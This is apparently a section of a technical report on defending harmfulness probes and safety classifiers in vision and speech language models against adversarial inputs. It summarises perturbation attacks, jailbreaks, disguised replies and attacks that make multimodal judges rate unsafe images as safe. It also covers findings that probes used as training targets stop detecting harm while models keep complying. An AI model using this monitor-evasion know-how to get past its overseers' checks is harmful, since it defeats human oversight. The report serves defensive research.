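In an adapter model, every pixel reaches the language model through the image encoder. An encoder that hardly reacts to small changes therefore protects everything behind it, including the probe. Schlarmann and colleagues built such an encoder in *Robust CLIP* (2024) by fine-tuning CLIP to minimize

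average over pictures x of max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

For each training picture, the researchers searched for the small change that disturbed the image encoder most, then trained the encoder to ignore it. The new encoder's output for unaltered pictures stays close to the original's, so a developer can use the encoder in an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the rest.

With the new encoder, slightly altered pictures no longer made LLaVA produce text an attacker had chosen, even though the attackers had white-box access. The encoder lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures, and lost more when training covered larger changes.

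The weak point is the perturbation budget used in training. The researchers trained for ε = 2/255 and 4/255, while many jailbreak images use 16/255 or have no limit. In the earlier illustration, a picture could move the probe's score by up to 16 at ε = 4/255, against a margin of 4. An encoder that made every derivative four times smaller would cut the possible shift to 4, which only just matches the margin, and at ε = 16/255 the shift could reach 16 again. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which uses encoders with much larger-scale adversarial training, also reports gains against jailbreaks, but neither study measured the effect on a harmfulness probe.

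Purification alters a picture before the model processes it, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of purification on Qwen2.5-VL in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. The model acted as a judge, rating how well a picture matched a description on a scale out of 100. Ordinary pictures averaged 75.4. The attacker had white-box access and tried to raise the rating, with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255.

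| Purification | Rating, attacker unaware of it | Rating, attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| JPEG compression | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Blur | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Random crop | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Diffusion-based denoising | 79.3 | No result |

Denoising with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, removed about 70% of the increase in the rating, and random cropping removed about two thirds. Against a prepared attacker, cropping removed less than a tenth, and JPEG compression and blur did nothing useful. There is no result for denoising against a prepared attacker, which is the result a developer would most want. Such a result would need careful interpretation, because denoising may only hide the gradient from the attacker.

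Purifying the images seems to reduce quality only slightly on this task. Two other attacks had hardly changed the ratings, and purifying their images moved the ratings by at most about half a point. Cropping and blurring would probably do more damage when a user asks about small print in a photograph.

Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and lets the probe vote on them. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the probe flags a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the majority then flags every picture within a distance

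R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Moving the picture by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and the majority can change only when Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

R is small compared with the changes made by the attacks in this report. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise, and the probe flags all of 1,000 noisy copies. The operator can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R = 1.23. An attacker who changes every value in a LLaVA-1.5 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 18.3, about 15 times as far. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers a change of only about 0.5/255 per value, which is less than one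 step in an 8-bit picture.

Smoothing also requires 1,000 runs of the model up to the probe's layer, which removes the probe's main advantage, its low cost. And the guarantee covers only the alarm. A probe that flagged everything would satisfy it perfectly, so the operator has to measure false positives on noisy harmless pictures separately. (SpeechGuard's defence adds noise to each recording but takes no vote, so it has no such guarantee.)

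### In the probe

A developer can also train the probe on adversarial images and recordings as well as text. For a linear probe, we can work out what this does. If an attacker could move the activation h by up to ρ in any direction, the lowest possible score would be

w·h + b − ρ‖w‖

Training against the worst case therefore requires harmful examples to clear the threshold by an extra ρ‖w‖. Real pictures move activations more easily in some directions than in others. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the pixel values, the earlier limit on how far a picture can move the score becomes ε · Σ|(Jᵀw)ᵢ|. Training should therefore look for a direction w that still separates harmful from harmless inputs but along which pixels can hardly move the activation.

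There may be no direction that is both informative and hard for an attacker to move. The model's weights are fixed, and the probe can only use the activations they produce. If every informative direction is easy to move, the developer can catch more attacks only by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Hardening improved the CLIP-based detector of Zhang, Mistry and colleagues by only six to eight points, even though its developers could train a whole classifier rather than just a linear probe. None of the studies described here trained a harmfulness probe on adversarial images and recordings and then attacked the new probe.

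A probe that averages scores over all positions can miss a harmful request when a picture adds hundreds of positions with low scores. If 35 text positions each score 4 above the threshold and 576 image positions each score 1 below it, the average is about 0.7 below the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues measured the same problem in text, using harmful requests inside very long prompts full of code. Their redesigned probe passes the activations through a small network, computes a weighted average for each run of ten neighbouring tokens, and takes the highest.

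| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

Taking the maximum score across the input solves the dilution problem, but with the linear probe it caused far too many false alarms. The redesigned probe kept most of the benefit and produced many fewer of them. Taking a maximum should also make an image attack harder, because the attacker has to keep the score low in every part of the input. However, the tests used only text prompts, and none were optimized against the probe.

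Adding probes at other layers has a similar effect, because each one adds an inequality that the attacker's image must satisfy. But sixteen linear probes on one 4,096-dimensional activation restrict at most 16 dimensions. Probes fitted to the same data also tend to point in similar directions, so an image that lowers one score will usually lower the others. Probes at different layers are not independent either, because the model computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before.

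Suppose each of three probes misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three, but if they made the same mistakes, 10% would. A developer can't tell from tests on ordinary inputs which case is closer to the truth, because an attacker looks for inputs on which all three fail.

### In the model

Another option is to change the model so that it cannot easily behave badly without the probe detecting it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with two text models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which researchers had removed the ability to refuse. At each training step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored their activations, and the training adjusted the model to lower the score. A penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary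 requests close to the original ones.

The researchers compared fixed probes with probes refitted to the model's current activations after every step. They used either one linear probe or a group of sixteen probes that shared a non-linear first step. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over 40 requests. These scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how harmful and useful a reply is. In the last column, the attacker supplied the first words of the reply.

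| Model and training | Direct request | GCG suffix | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| One fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Sixteen fixed probes | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sixteen updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| One fixed probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
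| Sixteen fixed probes | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| One updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Sixteen updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The fixed probes stopped objecting while the models went on complying. With one linear probe, the activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together across the boundary and remained easy to tell apart. Sixteen fixed probes did no better than one, which supports the worry that extra probes fail together. (Training can change a model's weights, so it has far more freedom than an image.)

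Updating the probes worked much better, but the evidence under attack is limited. GCG made both untrained models less harmful than a direct request did, so low scores under GCG are weak evidence of robustness. The updated probes clearly helped against the forced opening, which is a better test. The researchers acknowledge that neither attack took the probes into account. They also did not test images or audio.

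The researchers selected versions of the trained models that kept at least 95% of their average score on three ordinary benchmarks. These versions refused or partly refused at most 6% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests. However, they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful ones. Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and Mistral in particular often wrote broken text.

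Linear probes could still detect harmfulness after training. New probes fitted to the trained models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. But their direction differed from that of the old probes by up to about 90 degrees, so an operator who kept an old probe would have been measuring something almost unrelated. Developers who use this defence therefore have to refit the monitoring probe after training.

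*SPIRIT* (2025) defends speech models while they run by identifying the neurons that react most strongly to adversarial noise and patching their activations, without retraining the model. The paper reports robustness of up to 99% with little loss of usefulness, against attacks whose success rate reached 100% in some cases on unprotected models. Patching could also help a probe if it happens before the layer that the probe reads. An attacker who knows about the patch can include it when calculating gradients, so the 99% figure may not hold against such an attacker.

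### At the output

A probe works well alongside a classifier whose only input is the generated text. An adversarial image or audio file can affect that classifier only by changing the words of the reply. The attacker therefore needs a harmful reply that does not look harmful to the classifier, which is harder to achieve than changing the probe's score.

Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that disguise the model's reply. The model replaced the names of chemicals with harmless words or wrote in riddles, so the reply made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Such disguises can make the replies much worse. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

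One defence is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it in about 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system with separate input and output classifiers. The older system's rate would give about four in the same number of attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation.

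Context brings a new problem when the request is in a picture, because a classifier has to see the picture to understand the exchange, and the attacker can then target the classifier too. Wang, Pang and colleagues show how serious this can be. They used white-box access to the judge to add perturbations with ε = 8/255 to 750 unsafe pictures, so that Qwen2.5-VL would rate them as safe. The table gives its average safety ratings out of 100.

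| How the judge worked | Original unsafe pictures | Adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Short request for a safety score | 27.9 | 83.3 |
| Detailed safety policy | 11.2 | 54.9 |
| Separate questions for each rule | 81.8 | 98.7 |
| Several general questions | 32.1 | 60.2 |
| One general question | 46.5 | 86.2 |

Random noise moved these ratings by about 5 points at most. The attack was less effective on LLaVA-1.5 in three of the five cases, with increases of less than 6 points. Perturbations made on Qwen2.5-VL also hardly affected GPT-5. In that test, which measured picture quality rather than safety, ratings rose by 0.02 to 0.7 points. The paper calls the transfer to closed models robust, but gains this small don't support that.

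One component of the attack was designed only to make the judge's activations just before its answer resemble those for pictures with high ratings. Used alone, it raised the average in the first row from 27.9 to 73.9. A small change to a picture can therefore steer the activations at the position where many probes read them. However, these pictures did not also have to make a model give harmful answers.

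A multimodal judge can still help, because an attacker must then fool it as well as the probe and the guarded model. It will probably help most if its image encoder differs from the guarded model's and attackers can't get its weights. A developer could also run it alongside a text-only classifier and block a reply if either flags it, although this would combine their false positives.

### Two production systems

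In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an account of how they combine cheap probes with stronger classifiers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic | Kramár and colleagues, Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the probe monitors | Request and reply | Request only |
| Second stage | Classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini model with a classification prompt |
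| Share sent to second stage | About 5.5% of traffic | About 8% in one test |
| False positives | At most 0.05% of traffic | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, for the probe alone |
| Tests with images or audio | None reported | None among the test sets described |

In Anthropic's system, the probe scores every exchange. When the score passes a first threshold, the system runs a second classifier and bases the decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier.

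This arrangement should help against image attacks, because the first threshold can be low. If the scores of harmless exchanges were normally distributed, a threshold that 5.5% of them exceed would be about 1.7 standard deviations below one that only 0.05% exceed. An attacker would have to lower the probe's score by that much more to avoid the second classifier. But an image that lowers the score enough defeats the whole system, because the exchange never reaches the second classifier.

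Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but none of them found a single method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers could only query the system, so the results don't cover white-box attacks. Experts outside the main testing programme found such a method for an earlier two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

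Google DeepMind's design uses two thresholds. The probe alone classifies inputs whose scores are clearly low or clearly high, and the Gemini model classifies those in between. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these errors was large.

The two sets of results are hard to compare because Kramár and colleagues did not fix a refusal rate. They chose thresholds that minimized a weighted total of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. At its threshold, their selected probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% and 20.7%, respectively.

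The rewriting used one attempt per request and no feedback from the probe, so a detector-aware attacker would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
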